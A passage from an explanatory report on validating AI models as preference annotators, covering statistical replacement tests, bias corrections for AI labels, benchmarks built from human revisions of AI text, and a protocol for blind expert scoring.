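5. A paired t-test checks whether ρ(AI) is higher than ρ(Ana) − ε, where ε is a margin that the tester picks in advance. If it is, the AI has won against Ana.
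6. The tester repeats this for every person and tightens the significance thresholds to allow for the number of tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 pairs of responses. The AI and Ana tie on a pair if they pick the same response. They also tie if they differ but Ben and Carla split, since each then matches one of the two. One can beat the other only on pairs where they differ and Ben and Carla agree. Say there are 22 such pairs, and the AI matches Ben and Carla on 8 of them while Ana matches them on the other 14. Counting the 78 ties for both, ρ(AI) is 86% and ρ(Ana) is 92%, so Ana leads by 6 points, with a standard error of 4.7.

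Statisticians call ε a non-inferiority margin. It is the largest loss a researcher will accept in exchange for cheaper labels. The recommended values are 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. With a margin of 10, Ana's lead is 4 points below the margin, which is less than one standard error, so the AI doesn't win. With a margin of 20, her lead is 14 points below, about three standard errors, and the AI wins. The same labels can justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker, because the margin is larger for experts, who cost more.

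The test assumes that the AI is worse by more than the margin unless the data show otherwise. An adequate AI will often fail the test if the sample is small, so failing doesn't prove that the AI is inadequate.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. This is a fairly low bar, because any of 24 combinations could pass on each dataset. They recommend ranking AI annotators by the average of ρ(AI) over all the people, which is the probability that the AI does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. The number of wins is too coarse for ranking, because with three people it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

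Each person needs a separate t-test, so the same people have to label many of the same items. The human check for UltraFeedback meets this condition, and GPT-4 would probably have passed, since it agreed with the three students slightly more often than they agreed with one another. Crowdsourced data usually don't meet the condition, because each worker labels only a few items.

### AltRA-Test

In November 2026, a team that includes all three authors of the earlier test published a version that doesn't need the same people throughout. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, compare whole panels of labels and ignore who gave which label. Every item needs at least three human labels. The algorithm is:

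1. From a set of N items, draw N at random with replacement, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of each trio and replace one randomly chosen label in it with the AI's label.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, once for the all-human trios and once for the mixed ones.
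5. Compute the adjusted gap: (α_mixed − α_human) + 0.1 × (1 − α_human).
6. Repeat the whole procedure a few hundred times. The AI passes if the adjusted gap is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The second term in step 5 is the margin. Since 1 − α measures disagreement, an adjusted gap above zero means that 1 − α_mixed is less than 1.1 × (1 − α_human), so replacing a person with the AI increases the panel's disagreement by less than 10%. The margin is wider when people disagree more. The mixed panel's alpha must be above 0.89 when the human alpha is 0.90, but only above 0.208 when the human alpha is 0.28.

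The 10% limit applies to a panel of two people and one AI. The AI is in two of the panel's three pairs, so it can disagree with a person up to 15% more often than two people disagree with each other, assuming it uses each label about as often as people do. If two people disagree on 30% of items, the AI can disagree with a person on up to 34.5%.

Omar and colleagues chose the 10% figure using simulations in which they knew the right answers. A simulated AI that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. An AI that made more errors than the people passed less than 5% of the time on average, though one that was only slightly worse passed in 8% of runs. These rates barely changed when each simulated person labelled only one item.

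These simulations used four possible labels, but preference labels often have only two. With two labels, the better AI passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items, because chance agreement is higher and hides more of the difference. A team with plain A-or-B labels should plan for more than the 100 items that Omar and colleagues generally recommend. Human labels for the test are still cheap, since three labels on each of 300 pairs would cost $270 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid for AlpacaFarm.

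### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues then ran the test on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. Not all of the 18 models they tested could handle every kind of data, so there were 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which had the model reason first, 71 combinations passed (35.3%). With the best prompt for each combination, 95 passed (47.3%). The lower figure is the safer guide, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck. A team that wants to use the best prompt should choose it on one set of items and run the test on another.

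Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, also passed on 8 of 17. Results depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed at estimating star ratings from restaurant reviews, where replacing a person with an AI usually raised alpha from 0.72 to about 0.79. No model passed at rating the intensity of loneliness in a text. People reached an alpha of 0.90 on that task, and replacing one of them with any model using the default prompt lowered it to 0.61 or less.

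No model passed at rating persuasiveness either. Alpha was 0.31 for the human panel and 0.18 for the best mixed panel with the default prompt. This casts some doubt on studies, such as Lin and colleagues', that use an AI to judge persuasiveness.

Among models that passed with 300 items, the median model needed 111 items to pass, averaged over the datasets it passed on. This supports the advice that about 100 items are often enough, but the figure excludes every model that failed. Some of those may have been adequate annotators that would have passed with more items.

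One dataset, made up of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has known answers against which the test could be checked. The average person was right about 94% of the photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when items have a right answer. Preferences often don't have one, so the main support for using the test on them comes from the simulations.

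The verdict also depends on which test is used. On nine datasets where both tests could run, AltRA-Test accepted 44 of 94 combinations and the older test accepted 42, but they gave the same verdict in only 68 cases (kappa 0.44). AltRA-Test accepted nine models on a set of irony labels, where the older test accepted none, and four on a set of conversation-safety labels, where the older test accepted nine. Real data can't show which test was right, though AltRA-Test made fewer mistakes in the simulations.

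### The MultiPref preference data

MultiPref is the closest of the 20 datasets to ordinary preference labelling. Four people compared each pair of chatbot responses and rated how strongly they preferred one on a five-level scale. Their alpha was 0.28. The table shows alpha after an AI with the default prompt replaced one person in each trio. The outcomes in the last column follow from each model's total number of passes across all the datasets.

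| AI annotator | Alpha of mixed panel | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | yes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.30 | yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 | yes |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 | yes |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 | no |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 | no |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.24 | no |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | no |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.19 | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.14 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | no |

Gemma 3 12B seems to have passed with a majority vote over three prompts, while the two GPT-5.6 models appear to have failed with every prompt. Their alpha of 0.24 is above the limit of 0.208, but not by enough to rule out chance, so a larger sample might have reversed the result. Qwen3 14B and GPT-5.6 Terra also differ much less than their "yes" and "no" results suggest.

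Omar and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-4, so a team that uses it to label preferences would have to run the test itself.

### When people barely agree

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because a pass may then be meaningless. Suppose an AI labels at random, using each label as often as people do. In a mixed trio, only one of the three pairs of labels comes from two people, so alpha falls to a third of its human value. A human alpha of 0.28 would fall to 0.09, and the random AI would clearly fail. But a human alpha of 0.05 would fall to 0.017, a loss of 0.033, which is well within the margin of 0.095, so the random AI would pass.

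By this arithmetic, random labels come within the margin once the human alpha drops below about 0.13. The AI also has to clear the margin by more than sampling error, so in practice random labels start to pass at a slightly lower alpha. In the simulations, an AI labelling at random never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs below 0.05. The threshold of 0.2 leaves some room for safety.

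Human agreement on preference data is often below this threshold. On four sets where people chose between AI-generated images, web pages, videos or voices, the human alphas were 0.12, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.01. Agreement was also too low in Lin and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on persuasive texts, where people's kappa was 0.170, so a pass by GPT-4 would have meant little. The remedy is to get better human labels, with clearer criteria or more careful raters, before testing the AI.

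Even when human annotators agree reasonably well, passing the test shows only that the AI agrees with the people in the pool. An AI that repeats their mistakes will agree with them. It can also pass by siding with the majority and ignoring a smaller group, a problem discussed in a later section.

A biased AI can also pass. In the 200-pair example from the previous section, people preferred the longer response 60% of the time, the AI did so 80% of the time, and the two matched on 70% of pairs. Suppose two people match on only 66%. Their alpha is then 0.292, and replacing one person in each trio with the AI gives 0.295. With enough pairs, this AI passes, even though it picks the longer response 20 percentage points more often than people do. The bias matters more when the AI supplies every label in a training set, because it no longer shares a panel with two people who can outvote it.

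### Subtracting the bias

When a developer needs only an average, such as a win rate, it's possible to keep the biased AI and correct the result. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. The AI labels a large set of items, people label a small random sample, and the AI labels that sample as well. The corrected estimate is:

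θ = (1/N) × Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The first sum is over the N items that only the AI has labelled, and f is the AI's label. The second is over the n items that people have also labelled, and y is the human label. The second term is the AI's average error on those n items, and the formula subtracts it from the AI's average label on the N items to correct for bias.

Suppose the 200 pairs are the human-labelled sample, and the AI labels 10,000 more pairs and prefers the longer response in 80% of them. The bias measured on the 200 pairs is 80% − 60% = 20 points, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 20 points = 60%. Without the correction, the 10,000 labels would give a very precise but wrong estimate of 80%, with a standard error of 0.4 points.

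The corrected figure is much less precise. Its standard error is:

√(Var(f) / N + Var(f − y) / n) = √(0.16 / 10,000 + 0.26 / 200) = 0.036

The estimate that combines the AI and human labels has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The 200 human labels alone give the same estimate of 60% with a standard error of √(0.24 / 200), or about 3.5 points, so adding the 10,000 AI labels makes the estimate slightly less precise. The plain formula helps only if the difference between the AI and human labels has a lower variance than the human labels do, and here its variance is higher (0.26 against 0.24).

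A later version of the method, PPI++, fixes this by giving the AI labels a weight, λ:

θ = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) × Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ)]

With λ = 0, the estimate is the human average, and with λ = 1, it is the plain correction. The best weight depends on how strongly the AI and human labels are correlated. In this example it is about 0.43, and the standard error falls to 3.2 points. Getting the same precision from people alone would take about 230 labels, so the 10,000 AI labels add as much precision as about 30 more human labels would.

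The weight also affects the estimate itself. If the AI had preferred the longer response in 84% of the new pairs, the plain correction would give 64% and the weighted correction 61.7%. Part of the difference between 80% and 84% could easily be due to chance in which 200 pairs were drawn, and a weight below one allows for that.

Both formulas require the human-labelled pairs to be a random sample of the same kind of data as the rest. If a team sends only the hardest pairs to people, the AI's bias on those pairs won't match its overall bias, and the team has to reweight the pairs before using either formula.

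Another correction uses the AI's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds the AI's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate and can let them vary between parts of the data. In the simplest version of this idea, a tester notes that the AI picks the longer response in 91.7% of the pairs where people do, and in 62.5% of the pairs where people prefer the shorter one. The true share is then:

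(0.80 − 0.625) / (0.917 − 0.625) = 0.60

This approach suits a new set of pairs in which people's preferences may have shifted but the AI's two error rates are the same as before. If the AI is poor, a small change in its share changes the estimate a lot. Here the formula divides every change in the AI's share by 0.29, so a share of 84% instead of 80% would raise the estimate from 60% to 74%.

### How many human labels an AI can save

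Labelling more pairs with the AI barely helps after a point, because even unlimited AI labels, given the best weight, save only a share ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human labels. In the 200-pair example, ρ is 0.36, so the most that can be saved is 13%, and 10,000 AI labels already save nearly that much.

If both labels are equally common and the AI errs equally often in each direction, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. The saving then depends only on agreement:

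| Agreement with human labels | Human labels saved, at most |
|---|---|
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 64% |

GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time on MT-Bench when ties were left out. That rate of agreement would reduce the number of human labels needed by about half, while a rate of 70% would reduce it by about a sixth.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on methods that combine a few human labels with many AI ones. If the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

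A true-or-false quiz shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a new model and an AI judge each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge marks the new model's answer as correct whenever it matches its own. In the best case, they never make the same mistake, so the judge catches all 100 of the new model's errors but also rejects 100 right answers. The correlation between its marks and the truth is then 0.67, and each true label is worth 1.8 true labels used without the judge. If half of the judge's mistakes are on questions that the new model also got wrong, each true label is worth only 1.25. Models share many mistakes, and Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments than the theoretical limit.

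A judge that is clearly better than the model it evaluates, such as a large model grading a small one, can save more than half of the human labels. The limit applies when a developer evaluates a new model that may be better than any available judge, which is also when good human labels are hardest to get.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the 200-pair example. If one system always wrote the longer response, its win rate would be 60%. The AI matched people on 70% of pairs, so it would be more "accurate" than that system by the theorem's definition. The AI still saves only 13% in this example, because its labels correlate weakly with people's.

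### Correcting the training labels

A corrected win rate helps to compare finished systems, but training uses the individual labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, extend the same subtraction to training. Their first method, debiased DPO, changes the loss that DPO minimizes:

corrected loss = DPO loss on AI labels − (DPO loss on the human sample with AI labels − DPO loss on the human sample with human labels)

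Where the AI and the person chose the same response, the two terms in brackets cancel. Where they differ, the correction removes the push towards the AI's choice and adds one towards the person's. The human sample is smaller than the AI-labelled set, so each pair in it represents several. If people relabel a fifth of the data, each corrected pair counts five times.

The human-labelled pairs may also come from an older dataset, with responses from a different model. In that case, Xia and colleagues weight each pair by how much more likely its two responses are under the model that generated the responses in the AI-labelled data than under the original model. If one response is twice as likely and the other is 1.5 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 1.5 = 3. These weights can become extreme for long responses, because small differences in each token's probability multiply.

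In their main experiments, they took preference data, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI annotator, and then restored the true labels on a fifth of the pairs, which left 32% of all labels wrong. They compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on this same mixture, and with DPO on entirely true labels. In a further experiment, a small Qwen model served as the AI annotator and a larger one stood in for the human, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates, which for summaries and dialogue are from the low-temperature setting.

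| Task | DPO on the mixture | Debiased DPO | DPO on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, Qwen labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO recovers most of the performance lost to randomly flipped labels, a large gain. But random flips don't imitate an AI's bias well, because that bias pushes the labels in the same direction each time. The Qwen experiment is more realistic in this respect, and its gain is smaller. It involved no people, though, and the larger Qwen model both supplied the "human" labels and judged the results.

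The comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels. In the 200-pair example, the plain correction did slightly worse than the human labels alone, and the same could happen in training. Labels with 40% random errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth, so they would save at most 4% of the human labels when estimating a win rate. Xia and colleagues prove that the error of debiased DPO shrinks as the AI and people disagree less, but their bound leaves out the constants, so it can't show how much the AI labels add at a given level of disagreement.

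Their second method, debiased IPO, corrects an estimate of how often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of the starting model, and it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. On summaries at low temperature, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, while a policy trained on true labels reached 85.3%. An existing offline version of IPO, which makes no correction, did better than debiased IPO, at 73.1%.

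Giving the human labels extra weight raised debiased IPO's win rate further, to 77.6%, and helped on every task tested. Similarly, in the 200-pair example, the best weight for the AI labels in the weighted win-rate formula was well below one. A team that tries either method should also train a policy on its human labels alone, to find out whether the AI labels help.

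## Testing AI labels on texts that people have revised

Agreement rates, replacement tests and bias corrections all need people to choose between responses, and on many tasks people barely agree. Researchers can avoid the need for that choice by having a person improve an AI draft and presuming that the revision is better. The AI annotator then compares both versions, without any hint about which came first, and picks the better one.

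Suppose an editor takes the lively answer about alpacas and deletes the false claim that they carry riders. Both versions are equally lively, but only the original contains the falsehood. Raters who disagreed about whether a dull, accurate answer beats a lively, inaccurate one should have little trouble choosing between these two. Unrelated responses can differ in length, tone, content and accuracy at once, and both may be poor, whereas any real preference between a text and its revision has to come from the edits.

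Revised pairs cost more to produce. The professional writers discussed below earned $100 for editing 25 paragraphs, or $4 a pair, while an AlpacaFarm label cost 30 cents.

### Translators' corrections

Translation companies produce pairs of raw and revised translations as a by-product of their work. A professional corrects a machine translation before publication, which is called post-editing, and the company usually throws the raw version away. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue for keeping both. They cite earlier research in which people were less consistent when choosing between two translations than when rating each on a five-point scale. A rater choosing between two translations may have to decide whether fluency or faithfulness matters more. A post-editor starts from one text and changes what seems wrong, so the result should be better by that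 editor's own standard. Berger and colleagues call such preferences reliable "by construction", though a second translator could still prefer the raw version.

TowerBase, an open multilingual model, was trained on 7,000 English-German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English-Russian examples from Microsoft Office. Translators had left 6% of the German translations and 57% of the Russian ones unchanged. An unchanged translation shows no preference, so it can't be used to test an annotator.

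The team compared several training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce each correction. IPO, the relative of DPO from the previous section, trains it to favor the correction over the raw translation. Because the correction is always preferred, DPO would keep widening the gap between their scores, while IPO trains toward a fixed gap. The method in the last row of the table starts with supervised fine-tuning, then uses a loss that both rewards the correction and contrasts it with the raw translation.

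| Training | Quality, German | Quality, Russian | Correction more probable, German | Correction more probable, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 85.5 | 58% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.6 | 95.3 | 62% | 57% |
| IPO | 95.9 | 89.7 | 68% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning, then combined loss | 95.9 | 95.9 | 69% | 68% |

Quality here is the score from XCOMET-XL, an automatic metric. The last two columns show how often the model gave the correction a higher average log-probability per token than the raw translation.

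Supervised fine-tuning hardly taught the model to favour the corrections. A correction shares most of its words with the raw translation, so learning to write corrections also made the raw translations more likely, errors included. In Russian, the raw translations gained more than the corrections did. The untrained model also often translated the prompt's instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. IPO alone, which trains the model by contrasting two translations, didn't fully correct this.

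Berger and colleagues evaluated their models only with automatic metrics, and they also used one of these, XCOMET-XL, to decide when to stop training. A second metric, MetricX, also scored the combined training above supervised fine-tuning. But XCOMET-XL scored the best German model slightly above the professionals' corrections (95.9 against 95.6). The model may have translated better, or the metric may be biased towards machine output, and only human readers could determine which.

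### Professional writers' edits

Creative writing is a harder case because nobody can look up the right answer. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers could rewrite any phrase and assigned each edit to one of seven faults, such as cliché, purple prose or unnecessary exposition. One writer cut "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" to "The numbers stared back". The paper reports that the resulting corpus, LAMP, has 1,057 edited paragraphs with about eight edits each, while the team's later benchmark paper reports 1,282 pairs.

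The team also checked whether other writers liked the revisions. Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of a paragraph: the draft, a writer's revision and an AI revision. The versions appeared unlabeled and in random order, and no one judged a paragraph they had seen or edited before. Across 600 rankings, the writer's revision came first 65% of the time and the draft came last 60% of the time.

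Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report how often the writer's revision beat the draft, but a range can be calculated from their other figures. The average ranks, 1.50 for the writer's revision and 2.51 for the draft, are consistent with the 65% and 60% only if individual writers preferred the revision to the draft in roughly 76% to 85% of rankings. It is therefore reasonable here to presume that revisions are better, though about one judgement in five went against this.

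### The Writing Quality benchmark

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined LAMP's test set with four other datasets to make the Writing Quality benchmark. The table gives accuracy on three of the five parts. The second pairs paragraphs of New Yorker fiction by award-winning authors with AI imitations, and the human paragraph is assumed to be better. The third contains crowd votes on creative writing from Chatbot Arena. Guessing scores 50% on all three.

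| Annotator | LAMP | Authors and AI imitations | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 7.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 40.3% | 39.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.2% | 31.5% | 57.0% |
| o1 | 39.8% | 25.8% | 56.7% |
| o3 | 41.4% | 67.7% | 59.6% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 56.5% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Small model trained on LAMP scores | 76.1% | 100% | 51.0% |

The LAMP portion of the benchmark comes from 201 sets of three versions like those in the blind ranking. Each set gives three pairs, and the benchmark includes each pair in both orders, which makes 1,206 items. Only a third of them compare a draft with a writer's revision, and the others involve the AI revision. The correct answer is the version that most of the three writers ranked higher, even when that is the draft. The LAMP column therefore shows how often the annotator agreed with that majority, not how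 often it picked the writer's revision over the draft.

GPT-4o's 37.8% is an average over the three kinds of pair, and Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report a score for each kind. If GPT-4o scored 50% on the two kinds that involve AI revisions, it must have picked the writers' choice in only 13% of the draft-and-revision pairs. If it did badly on the two kinds with AI revisions, it could have scored above 50% on the draft-and-revision pairs.

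### What a score below 50% means

An annotator that knows nothing about writing should score about 50%, and so should one that always picks the first text, because every LAMP pair appears in both orders. GPT-4o scored 12 points lower, which is unlikely to be chance, since the standard error is 3.4 points even if each set of three counts as a single observation. It tended to prefer the texts that the writers had ranked lower, so reversing all its answers would raise its accuracy to 62%.

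Such labels would do more harm in training than random labels, because 62% of pairs would train the reward model to score the text the writers liked less above the one they preferred.

Errors in the benchmark's own labels can't easily explain a score this low. Suppose the presumed winner is better in 80% of pairs, and an annotator picks the better text 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the annotator scores 68%, the same as the agreement between two such raters in an earlier section. Wrong labels move the annotator's score towards 50%, but they can't lower it below 50% unless most of the presumed winners are worse.

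A more likely cause is that writers remove what AI models tend to write. The word "unspoken", for example, appeared in about 15% of LAMP's AI paragraphs and was far rarer in the published human prose. A model that has learned to write this way may also rate such writing highly, much as the models described in an earlier section favoured AI-written product descriptions.

Five worked examples raised GPT-4o's score by 32 points on choosing published authors' paragraphs over AI imitations, but barely changed its score on LAMP. o3 did better still on the authors' paragraphs but reached only 41.4% on LAMP. A model can evidently get better at choosing published authors' writing over AI imitations without getting better at predicting which of two edited AI paragraphs a writer would choose.

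### Small models trained on edits

The 76.1% came from a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained it on 1,000 LAMP pairs to predict the quality scores that the writers gave each paragraph before and after editing. Of the several versions, it did best on LAMP, while the version with the best overall score got 72.6% on LAMP. So the edits contain a pattern that a model can learn, and the vagueness of literary taste can't be the only reason for the large models' low scores.

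The small model may have learned the taste of one group, since its training edits came from the same small pool of creative-writing graduates as the test. On the Arena votes it scored 51%, slightly below GPT-4o, so a developer who wants to please the average chatbot user has little reason to use it.

To test the reward model on new texts, the team recruited nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts. Versions of the same models fine-tuned on the writers' edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft. The reward model scored the revisions and discarded any that scored below the draft. Three writers then ranked each draft against the top-scoring revision and one picked at random. The writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point.

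Because of the discarding step, the reward model always scored the draft lowest, so some of that agreement shows only that revision helped. The comparison between the two revisions is cleaner, with an average rank of 1.58 for the top-scoring one and 2.09 for the random one. This is decent evidence that the reward model can distinguish better revisions from worse ones.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) tests whether a model can identify content that a clinician would delete from an AI-drafted message to a patient, or recognize that there is none. Llama 3 8B agreed with the reference answers 17% of the time without examples, 63% with five, and 96% after training on 450 examples. The researchers wrote the reference answers themselves, with guidance from clinicians.

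That 96% should be compared with 74%, the score of another model in the test that nearly always answered that there was nothing to delete. Llama's 63% with five examples was therefore worse than giving the same answer nearly every time. When there was something to delete, the trained model marked exactly the expected text 84% of the time.

### Models released in 2026

The benchmark's published scores only cover models up to early 2025, so they aren't direct evidence of whether GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5 would prefer the writers' choices.

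Two related tests suggest that the problem persists. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first. The AI annotator, a Qwen model, rated the human drafts 310 for overall usefulness on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people rated human and AI stories about equally on most measures, while the AI annotator strongly favoured the AI stories. Both tests compare separately written texts, so they can't show how an annotator would treat a draft and its revision.

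Grammar correction is closer to revision, and the models looked better at judging it. Ryu and colleagues compared freer rewrites with more restrained corrections. Where people had reached a consensus, they preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of pairs, and the panel of three AI models preferred it in 66.7%. However, the published counts imply only 12 pairs, so the difference is two pairs.

### Are revisions really better?

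The most direct check comes from Kialo, a debate website where users suggest changes to one another's claims and moderators approve or reject them. Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Learning From Revisions*, sampled 315 approved revisions. Two of the three researchers judged that 292 (93%) improved the claim, eight made no difference and six made it worse. They couldn't agree on the other nine.

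That is close to the best case, because moderators had already filtered the revisions, and 195 of the 315 fixed typos or grammar or dealt with links, which are hard to get wrong. The judges also evidently knew which version was newer, since they were judging whether each revision had raised or lowered quality. LAMP's blind readers, who judged literary style, preferred the revision less often.

Paid editors don't always improve a text. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback on AI responses and gave it to separate editors. In the early rounds, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The final dataset pairs a bad edit of this kind with a good one for 3,274 responses. The bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors had an incentive to cut because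 deleting text is easier than writing it.

They also left out responses that most raters considered perfectly helpful, because an editor couldn't meaningfully improve them. As models get better, more drafts will be this good, and an editor who has to change something may make a good draft worse. The assumption that skilled people prefer human prose is also less reliable than it was. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes writers who lost confidence in their own judgement after learning they had chosen AI text over human text.

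Editors may also revise a text to fit a house style. Wikipedia's editors rewrite sentences that break its neutrality policy, which produces many pairs of original and revised text. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, gave GPT-4 single passages from such pairs, and it correctly classified them as biased or neutral only 61% of the time. But when GPT-4 rewrote biased passages itself, crowdworkers rated its version more neutral than the Wikipedia editor's 70% of the time. GPT-4 had also tidied up grammar and style, which may have influenced the ratings. Someone who used the editors' versions as the standard would be measuring conformity to Wikipedia's practice, which may not be what outside readers want.

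Finally, *Beemo* (2024), a collection of AI texts edited by experts, shows that moderate human editing can make AI text harder for detectors to identify, while editing by AI models makes little difference. Human edits must therefore remove some of the marks of machine writing. An annotator could prefer or reject a text because of those marks, without judging its quality.

### Checking the pairs

The first safeguard is to have independent readers compare the draft and the revision blind, as the LAMP writers did, and to drop pairs in which most readers prefer the draft. The readers should come from the audience that the labels are meant to represent. With Wikipedia, using experienced editors would probably leave a different set of pairs than using the general public.

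The labels also need to be checked for length bias. In HelpSteer3's programming tasks, editors made responses 35% longer on average, so an annotator that simply preferred longer responses would appear to judge code well. In LAMP, large deletions outnumbered large insertions by more than two to one, so the same annotator would tend to favour the drafts. One remedy is to recompute the score on pairs whose two versions have nearly the same length. The lengths have to match within each pair because averages can hide large differences. HelpSteer3's good edits, for example, added only 32 characters on average, but the standard deviation was 727. The score on all pairs is worth reporting as well, since the purpose of an edit is often to cut text.

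Running an AI-text detector on the same test helps check whether an annotator could score well just by spotting traces of AI writing. The detector Pangram scored 100% on the authors' paragraphs and their AI imitations, so a perfect score there doesn't prove that an annotator can judge prose. On LAMP, Pangram scored 56.5%, far below the small trained model, so that model must have used more than the signs Pangram detects.

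Researchers can also undo the edits and restore them one at a time. When Chakrabarty and colleagues did this on LAMP's test set, the reward model's median score rose by 0.2 points with each restored edit, although the model had been trained only on untouched drafts and finished revisions. A model that only counted signs of editing would produce the same steady rise, so the result doesn't prove that every edit helped. The method is more informative for an annotator that prefers the draft, because it shows which edit changes the verdict. If the annotator lowers its rating of the alpaca answer when an edit removes the false claim about riders, its labels aren't safe to use for factual questions. If it lowers its rating only when an edit removes a metaphor, the developer has to decide whether readers would also prefer to keep the metaphor.

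## Blind scoring by experts

In blind scoring, people judge texts without knowing which system or person produced them. Researchers can use it to check any preference labels, including labels on texts that nobody has revised. Most preference data pair two AI responses, so the raters shouldn't know which model wrote which response or see the AI annotator's verdict.

### A protocol

1. Draw the items at random before looking at any labels. A team that has already seen the labels can easily end up, even by accident, with pairs on which the AI does well.
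2. Remove the names of models and authors. Raters who know the source tend to judge the source as well as the text.
3. Randomize which response comes first, separately for each rater, because people can have position bias too. Shuffle the items as well, so that tired raters don't always reach the same ones last.
4. Give both responses the same formatting, and cut greetings and stock phrases that reveal the writer. Leave the rest of the content alone, since the experts are there to judge it.
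5. Fix the question and the possible answers in advance. If the team decides afterwards how to count ties, it can pick the rule that gives the best result.
6. Have at least three experts judge every item alone. Two experts who disagree leave no majority, and experts who confer may just follow the most confident one.
7. Compare the experts' labels with the AI's only after all the experts have finished. The AI should answer the same question about the same cleaned texts.

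*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a check that follows much of this protocol. The researchers drew three items at random for each of 53 medical conditions, 159 in all. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the grading criteria judged an AI model's answers without seeing one another's verdicts or the AI grader's. The researchers used the physicians' majority verdict as the reference.

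The rule for accepting the AI grader is weaker. The grader passes if its score is no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes it easier to pass. The replacement tests described earlier put the burden of proof on the AI instead.

Scoring more pairs makes the result more precise. If the AI and the experts agree about 75% of the time, the margin of error is 12 percentage points with 50 pairs, 6 points with 200 and 4 points with 400. So 200 pairs will usually reveal that an annotator is ten points worse than a typical expert, but not that it is three points worse. Szymanski's team, whose study appears below, paid each expert $75 to judge 25 pairs, or $3 a pair. At that price, having three experts judge 200 pairs each would cost $1,800.

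### What raters do when they know the source

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a source label changes people's choices. The study paired human-written texts with versions by GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 16,200 judgements from crowd workers. Some workers saw no source labels, some saw true ones ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and some saw the same labels swapped. The table shows how often they preferred the text a person had actually written.

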